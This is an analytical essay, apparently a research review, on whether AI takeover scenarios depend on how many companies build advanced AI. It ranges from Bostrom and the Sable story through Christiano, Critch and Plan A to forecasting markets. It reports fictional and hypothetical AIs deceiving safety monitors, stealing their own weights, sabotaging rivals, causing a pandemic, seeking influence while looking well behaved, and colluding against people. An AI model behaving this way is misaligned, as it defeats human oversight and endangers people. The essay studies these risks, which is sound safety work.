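Takeover stories describe how AI could end up controlling the world against people's wishes, as it does in the race ending of AI 2027. In one kind, a single AI system gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. In the other, companies and governments hand more and more work to many AI systems until they can't take it back, and no single system is responsible.

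Takeover stories with one AI system seem to assume one leading developer, and those with many systems seem to assume several, but a writer may have chosen the number only to keep the plot simple. Changing the number shows how much a story depends on it. If a one-system story still works when the leader has three equally advanced rivals, the writer has only left the rivals out. If a many-system story still works when one company develops all the AI, the competition that drives it must be between parties other than AI developers.

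### Bostrom's argument for a single winner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a single winner in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than other people's work does.
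2. It then improves quickly and becomes superintelligent.
3. The next project is some way behind, much as countries took months or years to match each other's nuclear weapons and rockets.
4. If takeoff is shorter than this lag, the leader has a superintelligence before anybody else reaches the crossover.
5. The leader, or its AI, can then stop the other projects for good.

In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival six months behind would reach the crossover three months after the leader had finished. The example becomes a takeover story if the leader's AI is misaligned; otherwise, the people who run the project have the advantage.

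In Bostrom's scenario, rivals fail to stop the leader because they are still working on much weaker AI when the leader finishes its takeoff, even if they are numerous and well funded. Step 4 would fail if three rivals were exactly level, but exact ties are unlikely. Suppose each developer reaches the crossover at a random moment in the same year, independently of the others. With n developers and a takeoff that lasts a fraction T of a year, the chance that the first finishes before the second starts is (1 − T)^n.

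| Length of takeoff | Two developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 96% | 93% |
| Three months | 56% | 32% |
| Six months | 25% | 6% |

The conclusion that one project wins hardly depends on whether there are two developers or four if takeoff lasts a week, but it depends a lot on that number if takeoff lasts three months. Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days and a moderate one as lasting months or years, and considers both more likely than a slow one. The conclusion could therefore easily fail in a moderate takeoff. Real developers also copy each other, so they should be closer together than if their dates were random.

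### Sable and its rivals

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a story about an AI called Sable. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* notes that the book presents this story as just an example. SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarises the plot. During an overnight test, Sable starts to think in ways that the safety monitors at its developer, Galvanic, don't recognise. After its release, it steals its own weights and sets up a copy that nobody watches. It then spends about five months gathering money, computers and influence, and by then its main concern is other developers' AI.

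Sable's rivals are other AI companies and some military labs. It keeps the companies from stopping it by staying hidden, corrupting their training runs and turning their researchers against them. It can't reach some of the military labs because their networks have no outside connection. Partly because of the threat from rival AIs, Sable causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months and leaves the survivors dependent on a smaller version of Sable for treatment. It doesn't become superintelligent until three years after it left Galvanic, because before then it can't improve itself without risking a change to its goals.

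The rivals seem to start more than five months behind, since after five months Sable is still trying to prevent an equal from appearing. But even a rival a year behind could normally catch up within three years. Sable wins by holding the others back, unlike Bostrom's leader, which improves faster than anyone can follow.

If three other companies had AIs as good as Sable from the beginning, the sabotage would fail. Sable couldn't stop the creation of AIs that already existed, and those AIs might notice what it was doing. During the pandemic, people could get their treatments from another company's AI and ask it where the disease had come from.

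People might not survive even if there were other AIs, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect those to be misaligned too. The book's coda treats only the story's ending as a prediction, that humanity has no chance against superintelligent AI if development continues in a competitive arms race. An arms race requires several developers, so the book's argument assumes rivals, but the story leaves out what their AIs would have done. This omission matters much more to a reader who thinks one in four companies might succeed at alignment than to one who is sure they would all fail.

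Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* also follows one company's misaligned AI, which provokes a war between the United States and China before biological weapons kill most people. The war partly replaces the long lead in Bostrom's argument, because it keeps the two strongest governments busy with each other. It would be harder to start if three companies had equally capable AIs, since either government could ask another company's AI to check the reasons for fighting. Like the Sable story, Clymer's plot depends on nobody with a comparable AI looking where they would detect the misaligned AI's plan.

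### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local and worldwide progress

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get so far ahead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the usual scenario, in which a single AI system and a small team start with "resources that are tiny on a global scale" and then make one big innovation. Hanson asks how they could go on to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

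*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's arguments about this from 2008 onwards. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself far beyond everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, a "fast, local increase in capability" that takes weeks or hours.

One of Hanson's examples is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team looked well placed to get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, if any small group could. But its tools never made it radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come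 from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also compares the three biggest jumps in growth so far. The first humans displaced their competitors almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. The first industrial regions gained a smaller advantage and depended on a large economy around them. Hanson attributes the shrinking advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, and expects the next jump to be worldwide too.

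Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that AI projects were more like species, which don't share genes with each other, because the projects wrote most of their own code and took little from each other beyond published libraries. He also argued that much of what holds back an economy, such as poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, wouldn't plausibly apply to a single mind. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have mostly the same architecture, and he took this as evidence that evolution hadn't run into steeply diminishing returns. Hanson thought a factor of four was far from enough to show this.

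The industry has since moved closer to Hanson's picture of sharing. Today's leading language models descend from a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and people and ideas move between the companies all the time. But the leading companies also have far more resources than the team Hanson described. OpenBrain in AI 2027 doesn't start from almost nothing, so Hanson's objection is weaker against that scenario.

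Hanson and Yudkowsky agree about more than their debate's reputation suggests. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. More competitors mean a smaller gap between first and second place, but a larger one between first place and the average. Leaks and shared standards narrow the gaps, and the gaps widen if past wins help a competitor win again. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added some factors, including how quickly a project's output feeds back into its own improvement. They mostly disagree about the size of these effects. Hanson also said there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to work on it.

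If Hanson is right, the AI in a one-system story would not become strong enough to overpower everyone else. People could still lose control to many systems at once.

### Christiano: easy measurements and the search for influence

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes such a loss in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first of its two parts is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can make an AI very good at reducing reported crime, but training one to prevent crime is much harder because nobody can measure that directly. The police could therefore end up with systems that suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Companies, investors and legislators have similar problems. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for anybody to correct.

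The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Testing for good behaviour may only teach it to look well behaved. Such AIs are useful until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster makes many automated systems fail together. If people can't recover from that, the AIs no longer have a reason to cooperate with them.

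Competition matters less in Christiano's scenario than one might expect. In the first part, it stops countries from slowing down, because any that did would fall behind economically and militarily. In the second part, the dangerous selection happens during training, and one company can do all of it. Competition might even help, since Christiano writes that influence-seekers can come to dominate a system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them".

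Christiano has partly considered the case of a single developer. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects essentially the same problems to occur inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

A single developer that sold its AI to everybody could slow down without another developer overtaking it, so the pressure to keep going would be weaker. Countries could still fall behind their neighbours by using the AI less. Failures might also become more likely to happen together, because courts, banks and armies would all depend on closely related models with the same flaws.

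A single developer could also make the AIs easier to understand. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. He added that removing almost any single factor he discussed would still leave some risk. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he imagined handing the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to take it back. This would be true whether the AIs came from one company or ten.

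### Critch: the production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) relies more on competition. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front.

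In the main story, researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing technology companies use it to build software that can do a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin trading mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary for meeting everyone's basic needs to be shut down. The firms eventually use up resources that people need to live.

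Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the second retelling, governments try to regulate the web, but countries with looser rules attract its business and the stricter ones give in. The ending is the same each time. This is more testing than most stories get, but Critch changes the order of events and who carries them out without changing the number of AI developers.

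Competition between the firms that use the software, and between the countries that want their business, drives the story. Even if one developer supplied all the management software, firms without it would still fall behind. But the process would be less robust, because that developer could refuse to serve fully automated firms, and they would have no other supplier. It might not want to refuse, since it would earn money from every sale. Its power to refuse also wouldn't last, because in the story a firm inside the web develops software that can upgrade the management software, and a firm that can do this no longer needs the original supplier.

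Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that such failures depend more on the structure of the market than on what particular firms do. He would look at whether there are monopolies, among other things. By this standard, replacing several developers with one is a bigger change than any in Critch's retellings.

In another of Critch's stories, the flash war, two countries each set up a system that detects attacks and retaliates automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. This could happen even if both countries had bought their systems from the same company, so the story doesn't require more than one developer.

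Critch accepts that a single AI could also cover the Earth with factories, but thinks this is more likely when several compete, because the ones that produce fastest win. Having a single developer therefore makes the outcome less likely in Critch's view.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in all these roles, people may still vote and shop, but governments and companies will have less reason to care what they choose.

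Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies with states funded by oil revenue. Oil states depend less on taxes from their citizens and can be less responsive to them. A government funded by AI companies might become less responsive too. Redistributing the money wouldn't fully solve the problem, because citizens who depended on the state for their income would have even less power over it.

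People in this account have many reasons to let AI take over, and only some of the reasons involve competition:

| Reason to use AI instead of people | Who has to be competing |
|---|---|
| Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that don't | Firms |
| Countries that rely on human officials and soldiers fall behind | States |
| An AI can be copied at once, while a person takes years to train | Nobody |
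| Employers of people pay for minimum wages, safety rules and social security | Nobody |
| People stop learning skills that AI may soon have | Nobody |
| AI officials, if controlled, don't build up power of their own | Nobody |
| AI companions have unlimited patience | Nobody |

None of these reasons depends on competition between AI developers. If there were only one developer, firms would still race to adopt its AI, people would still stop training for jobs the AI could do, and governments might still prefer it to human officials.

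A developer with no rivals is less likely to lose control through this process. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who resist the pressure to use less human labour lose out to people who don't, but such a developer could keep humans in charge without losing out to anybody. It could also charge so much for its AI that a large part of the world's income went to its owners. Most people would still lose their influence, but to a small group of other people, which is closer to Forethought's worry about a single Western project than to the disempowerment of humanity as a whole. For all of humanity to be disempowered, the owners would have to give up control for a reason other than competition, such as convenience or an inability to follow what their AI was doing.

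*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. The many agents could still all come from one developer. Copies of one company's AI could be doing millions of jobs in thousands of organisations, with no single copy or event causing the loss of control.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. If progress does continue, one developer might reach superintelligence well before people had handed over most of their work. A gradual story therefore also assumes either that takeoff is slow enough for the economy to change first, or that no developer gets far enough ahead to interrupt the process.

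### Would misaligned AIs cooperate?

Rival AIs protect people only if they don't join forces against people, as they do in both of the AI Futures Project's stories. In a fast version of Critch's production web, three automated organisations that are covering the Earth with factories agree to divide the planet and the space above it among themselves. If such bargains are easy to make, three other AIs as capable as Sable might join it instead of obstructing it.

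Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that having many equally powerful AGIs with different goals wouldn't keep people safe, partly because the AGIs could cooperate well enough to act as one. People who agree sometimes compare humanity to the nations that Europeans colonised. European powers often fought each other, but they divided up most of Africa with fairly little fighting among themselves, and an African kingdom couldn't rely on their rivalry to protect it.

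*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, makes a less gloomy comparison, between humans living with AGIs and cats living with humans. Cats get people to feed them, pet them and often give them medical care, which is more success than the post's author would have predicted a thousand years ago. But people also cooperate to spay cats, who have no say in it. A weaker group can do quite well as long as the stronger one doesn't badly want something else.

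There are good reasons to doubt that AIs from different developers would cooperate so easily. Arguments for easy cooperation often assume that the AIs can read each other's code or merge their goals. But companies guard their models closely, so an AI at one company would have trouble checking whether an AI at another was telling the truth. A developer, by contrast, can inspect its own AI directly, and will probably use other AIs to help.

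The first approach is also risky, because the other AI might be aligned or might prefer a reward for reporting the plot. If an AI contacted three others and each independently had a 30% chance of reporting it, the plot would stay secret only about a third of the time (0.7^3). But the AI could wait until people depended on it too much to act on a report, and AIs with similar training might all react the same way.

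Copies of one AI can cooperate much more easily than different AIs can. xuenay (2016) thought that AIs that put their group's interest first were most likely to appear if a single actor had created them all. AIs that shared enough information could equally well count as one AI with many parts. The count can be arbitrary, as it is in the Sable story. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the book with a video version. Sable runs on 200,000 GPUs as one mind in the book, "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories", but is a large number of separate copies in the video, and the takeover happens in both.

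Misaligned AIs could therefore cooperate more easily if they all came from a single developer, since they might start with the same goals and would not need to bargain. This is a practical reason to have a second developer's AI check the first developer's AIs. In Veld's story, the government learned something from having Elara-3 examine Agent-4. Another copy of Agent-4 would have had every reason to say that nothing was wrong.

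## Scenarios that vary or choose the number of developers

CFG in July 2025 and the Government Office for Science in June 2026 each described five futures, with one dominant company in some and many competitors in others. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan for deliberately reaching a world with several comparable developers.

### Fast or gradual, centralised or decentralised

CFG describes five scenarios, each with two endings. It sorts them by whether AI that automates research makes progress very fast or progress levels off, and by whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete.

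The two questions simplify a larger framework. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine that were fairly independent. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised these with advice from 20 outside experts. Centralisation isn't one of the nine questions, but several are relevant to it, such as whether there is a clear front-runner.

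CFG rules out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is a multilateral agreement. This makes sense for an American front-runner, which would have to be a year ahead of everyone, including China. Read literally, though, the rule also excludes any scenario in which a Chinese company is a year ahead. CFG also rules out an arms race without automated AI research, so big state-backed rivalries appear only in the fast scenarios.

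| Scenario | Pace | What it assumes | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Extra compute stops helping much, and smaller, cheaper models spread | Cheap AI for everyone; open models cause a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | Gradual | Compute remains the key to progress, and a few companies dominate | AI agents drive growth; companies become too powerful for governments |
| Diplomacy | Fast | A major AI incident slows development | A controlled path forward; an unstable pause |
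| Arms Race | Fast | The US is only slightly ahead of China, and governments back AI projects | War; a long standoff |
| Takeoff | Fast | Automated research leads to superintelligence | Humans lose control; developers are spread around the world |

Plateau and Big AI both assume gradual progress, but AI development is decentralised in Plateau and centralised in Big AI. The bad ending of Plateau is about misuse. FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027, rivals poach its researchers, and four months later OmniAI publishes the weights of a model about as good. A research group removes OmniAI's safeguards by December. Hackers then use the model to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, and nobody can take the weights back. Such misuse is harder in Big AI because the US has restricted open models after a series of deepfake crises. The danger there is that a handful of companies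 control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

The contrast between Plateau and Big AI is sensible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of developers. The largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3 a year in Big AI, and the agents in Big AI are much more capable. If Big AI has a stronger economy, better AI could fully explain it. The number of developers also depends partly on other assumptions, such as how much compute matters. Companies with huge datacenters dominate when compute is decisive, but otherwise lose much of their advantage.

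The labels "centralised" and "decentralised" can also be misleading. Big AI counts as centralised even though it has several dominant companies, and Plateau counts as decentralised with FrontierAI four months ahead of OmniAI. Progress is much faster in AI 2027, so a four-month lead there would be enough to make OpenBrain the only company that matters, but it wouldn't make OpenBrain a clear front-runner by CFG's definition.

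The two endings of Takeoff come closest to comparing different numbers of developers under fast progress. CFG added the ending with developers around the world after DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open models, which suggested that the American lead might narrow. This is a good example of changing an assumption about concentration in response to evidence, but CFG made the change in the final review rounds, without structured feedback from the outside experts.

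### Distribution in the UK's scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* includes concentration among its six "critical uncertainties", under the name "distribution and model access". The Government Office for Science used much the same method as for its 2023 scenarios. For that earlier set, it combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties to get 32 combinations, cut these to 13, and had experts vote for the final five.

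Slow Burn and Open Frontier, two of the 2026 scenarios, are the best pair to compare in either set. AI progress slows after 2028 in both, and the office describes what AI can do by 2030 in almost the same words.

| Score from 1 to 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | About 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | Between 2 and 3 |
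| Global cooperation | 3 | About 2 |

In Open Frontier, open models are nearly as good as closed ones, so businesses switch to them to save money, and the valuations of the leading companies fall. American, European and Chinese providers share the market. Countries such as the UK depend less on the United States, but China sets the technical standards in most regions, so some of that dependence shifts to China. Criminals also get better AI, and attacks generally outpace defences.

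Higher distribution is a plausible cause of the lower security score, since anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. It is a less convincing explanation for the difference in adoption, because people in Slow Burn use AI cautiously due to legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition, none of which depends much on how many companies make the AI. The two slowdowns also have different causes. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips, which alone could lower the cooperation score.

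The scenarios with faster progress have lower distribution scores. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work from 2029, most of the profits go overseas, and the UK becomes more dependent on the US. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, the US controls access to it, and China is close behind. The resulting arms race sidelines safety, so a low distribution score doesn't mean that the leader has time to be careful.

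None of the scenarios in this set combines an AI takeoff with many companies and countries at the frontier, so they would not help a minister judge whether more developers would make a takeoff safer or more dangerous.

### Plan A: several companies in several countries

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a recommendation written, like *AI 2027*, as a story with dates. In it, the US and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

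In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo describes four principles behind the plan: governments should prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion, make companies publish their research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the new datacenters easy to destroy in case the deal fails.

The existing companies keep operating under Plan A. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The companies train their models below a capability ceiling, which the US and Chinese governments raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it when AIs are about as good as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment. Alexander thinks China would accept the plan because it is losing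 the race, so an "enforced tie" would be an improvement.

Without a deal, the plan's authors expect the race to continue in one of three ways:

- **Plan D.** The companies go as fast as they can.
- **Plan C.** The US uses up some of its lead on safety. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo put that lead at about six months, so the US could slow down by only a few months.
- **Plan B.** The US slows down a little and also holds China back, perhaps by sabotage.

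Kokotajlo expects few companies to survive such a race. If the survivors were all in one country, that country could destroy its foreign competitors and would have a reason to do so before they caught up. The plan therefore calls for several countries as well as several companies. Kokotajlo calls several companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen", since the government could nationalise them all.

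The plan doesn't set a final number of developers. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists a model of how many companies would be at the frontier under different plans as something still to build. Kokotajlo would prefer more developers to fewer. The plan is much more definite about the gaps between developers, because a company at the ceiling can't legally get further ahead.

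### How publishing research closes the gaps

The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides datacenters into those that serve customers, which stay private, and those that train new models. Almost everything in the training datacenters is open to the public, including code, experiments and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone can buy compute there and run experiments on unfinished models.

The weights stay secret. To make them hard to steal, the centers limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, auction this capacity, and publish a copy of everything that leaves. If a model's weights took up ten terabytes, a thief who won every auction would need almost four months to extract them.

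Followers then catch up by reading the leader's algorithms. Because each government can see what the other's companies are doing, the two can agree on a slower pace, which gives followers time to use what they have read. A company also has less reason to look for a dangerous but powerful method if its competitors will get it immediately.

The slower pace probably matters more than the transparency. The supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, and that 47% would leak even if researchers worked inside a secure site and went home occasionally. Publishing everything therefore adds only 20 percentage points, though it also lets outsiders check whether a company has trained its AI to be secretly loyal to somebody.

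Followers also need chips. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, gives Plan A's figures for shares of the world's compute.

| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 45% |

Without this change, companies in India or Europe could read all the research and still be unable to train a frontier model.

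Kokotajlo says that slowing down and publishing research will "naturally" let others catch up, so the plan's equal developers are partly a goal and partly a forecast of its rules' effects. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Richard Ngo, who commented on the plan as the team wrote it, complained that it was hard to tell its aims from its attempts at realism. The complaint seems fair here, since a company could have the chips and the algorithms and still lack good staff, or the private training data that makes up much of the remaining 33%.

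### What changed since AI 2027

| | AI 2027, slowdown ending | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast | Recommendation |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2040 |
| American companies | Five merge into OpenBrain | Remain separate |
| Algorithms | Secret, though China has stolen a model | Mostly public |
| China | Still racing in early 2028 | Makes a deal before takeoff |

In AI 2027, the President makes time for safety research by giving OpenBrain most of the country's compute, so that it can pause and still beat DeepCent. In Plan A, a deal with China provides that time, so the American companies don't need to merge. Anyone who thinks such a deal is impossible therefore has a stronger reason to favour one big project. Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments do something like what it proposes, and around a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

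Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too.

### More developers to watch

One objection to having more developers is that each one might cheat. If each independently has a 1% chance per year of trying to, the chance of at least one attempt over ten years is 18% with two developers (1 − 0.99^20) and 63% with ten (1 − 0.99^100).

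The plan deals reasonably well with additional companies. Inspectors watch datacenters, and several companies share each training campus, so another company doesn't necessarily add another site. Public records also let rivals and academics look for violations, and a cheater would find it harder to predict what thousands of strangers might check than what a few overworked officials would. The plan estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

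*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has a lot about monitoring and almost nothing about how the parties would make decisions. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the US and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. This might work for two governments, but additional countries are harder to deal with. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", a role that keeps decisions simple but may not satisfy countries that together have 45% of the world's compute.

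### A discovery by a small lab

The deal works by controlling large datacenters, so a small lab that found a way to build superhuman AI on ordinary hardware could ignore it. Some readers think this is likely, especially if the best research is public. The number of developers that matter could then jump from a handful to thousands.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender replies that sudden improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, and that critics need a reason to expect more of them under Plan A. One reason is that the plan gives many more people access to frontier methods and models. But much algorithmic progress seems to work only at large scale, and small labs can also look for low-compute methods if the race continues.

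Alexander accepts a slower version of the problem. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once academic hardware can train dangerous AI, two countries that don't trust each other can no longer verify a deal. He treats this as a reason to finish within a few decades.

### Dry tinder

Davidson, who gave feedback on a draft, raises a more serious objection. The plan holds back software progress while datacenter construction continues, so total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. If the deal broke down, an intelligence explosion would be much faster than if there had been no deal.

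The AI Futures Project is unsure how much the explosion speeds up with more compute. Davidson cites its estimate that ten times the compute makes the explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his guess was about three times, and the project's list of further work suggests six. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would, in 2033, take about six weeks at the lowest estimate, two weeks at the middle one and ten days at the highest. By 2040 it would take less than five days at any of them.

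This would undo the plan's main achievement. Even if developers had been level for a decade, one that broke the rules two weeks before the others might finish before they had properly started. Each developer would know this and be tempted to break the rules first, and the plan would have increased the number able to do so.

The AI Futures Project proposes backing a deal between the US and China with mutually assured compute destruction. The US would build its new datacenters in places within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in places within US reach, such as Canada. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the new datacenters and return to roughly the compute they had before. Kokotajlo considers this a fail-safe that makes the plan less risky but isn't strictly necessary.

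Davidson doubts that it would work. The other side might need days to notice a violation and destroy the datacenters, which could be too long. It might also decide not to destroy them. If the US cheated, China would have to give up most of its own economy to punish it, because the robots and chip factories would have to be destroyed too. China's compute would also fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth.

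A third power makes this worse. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some datacenters within reach of the US and others within reach of China. The US could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself, and China and Europe could cheat together. A balance of threats that might barely hold between two countries becomes much less stable with three, which is a problem for a plan that aims to have several.

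Davidson would instead start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if this proved unsafe, but they would be very reluctant to destroy datacenters they had already built. The AI Futures Project would like somebody to write a version of the plan that mainly limits compute. Limiting compute would make a breakdown less dangerous, but as Davidson acknowledges, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. A discovery by a small lab would also become a bigger worry.

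Davidson also worries that closing the gaps would help China. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would have the same algorithms as the US and far more chips than it has now. It might then win the race, which Davidson thinks would probably produce a global dictator. Even so, he is sympathetic to Plan A because he expects it to reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

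## Forecasting questions about who builds AGI first

A question about who builds AGI first lists the candidates. On Metaculus, people give each candidate a probability and earn points for accuracy. On prediction markets such as Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket, they buy shares that pay out if a candidate wins, and the share price serves as a probability. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

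These numbers don't indicate how concentrated forecasters assume AI development will be. Forecasters could pick one big favourite without assuming a single-leader world, or give four developers equal odds without assuming a close race. A few other questions on the same platforms do bear on concentration.

### How the rules pick a winner

Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* has unusually detailed rules. Traders choose among five named companies or groups of companies, "another specific company", a government or coalition of governments, and one option for universities, non-profits and independent researchers. To count as AGI, an AI must match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, unless AI researchers widely agree that somebody has already built AGI.

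The market's winner is the first developer to reveal AGI, even if another company built it earlier and used it in secret. If nobody has AGI by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so the price combines a forecast about AGI with one about who will be ahead at the end of 2029. After a merger, the partner that leads the research wins. If neither clearly leads, the option higher on the list wins, which favours OpenAI, the first option listed.

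The "Other" option deserves more attention than it usually gets. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* covered a contest in solving abstract puzzles. Forecasters gave OpenAI 29%, Google 17% and "Another organization" 28%, and "Another organization" was the correct answer. A Manifold question repeats an April 2023 list of frontier labs that contains OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The list also names Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as labs that would join with about ten times more training compute. It omits xAI and DeepSeek because neither company had announced itself yet.

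Platforms handle ties differently. In Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, two models tied for first place would each get 50%, whereas under Kalshi's 2024 rules a tie resolved to No. Good Judgment Open used the order of the list as its last tie-break. A forecaster certain that OpenAI and Google would tie should therefore give each company 50% under Manifold's rule and 0% under Kalshi's, but should give 100% to the company listed first under Good Judgment Open's.

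These rules cover only exact ties. If two companies reached AGI a week apart, the question would resolve to the first, just as it would if the lead were a year. The resolution doesn't record the size of the lead, which is what matters for concentration.

Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* is even less informative, because it resolves YES if either country announces AGI first or if both do so on the same day. Its price of 60% therefore doesn't show which country is ahead. Only three people had traded on it.

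### The favourites

The most direct question is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?*, which opened in August 2025. The latest percentages are from June 2026, when the question had 78 forecasters, a number that rose to 98 by July. Traders in the Manifold market on human-level AGI disagree a lot with the Metaculus forecasters.

| | Metaculus, 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, April 2025 | Manifold, November 2025 |
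|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 34.6% | 33.1% | 20% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.6% | 31% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 26.4% | 16% | 12% |
| Everyone else | 26.0% | 18.9% | 33% | 36% |
| Forecasters or traders | 61 | 78 | 51 | 60 |

On Metaculus, Anthropic gained about eight percentage points and overtook OpenAI. Most of the gain came from "everyone else", and Alphabet lost only 1.5 points. On Manifold, OpenAI was the favourite in both snapshots, but The Information reported around the end of 2025 that two Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind to develop AGI first. Traders therefore disagree within Manifold as well as between the two sites.

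The main real-money markets on AGI are bets on when a company will announce it. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a Kalshi market listed by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, requires a company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. In June 2026 traders gave this a 71% chance of happening before 2030. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* depends only on OpenAI's own announcement and stood at 44% for the same deadline in April.

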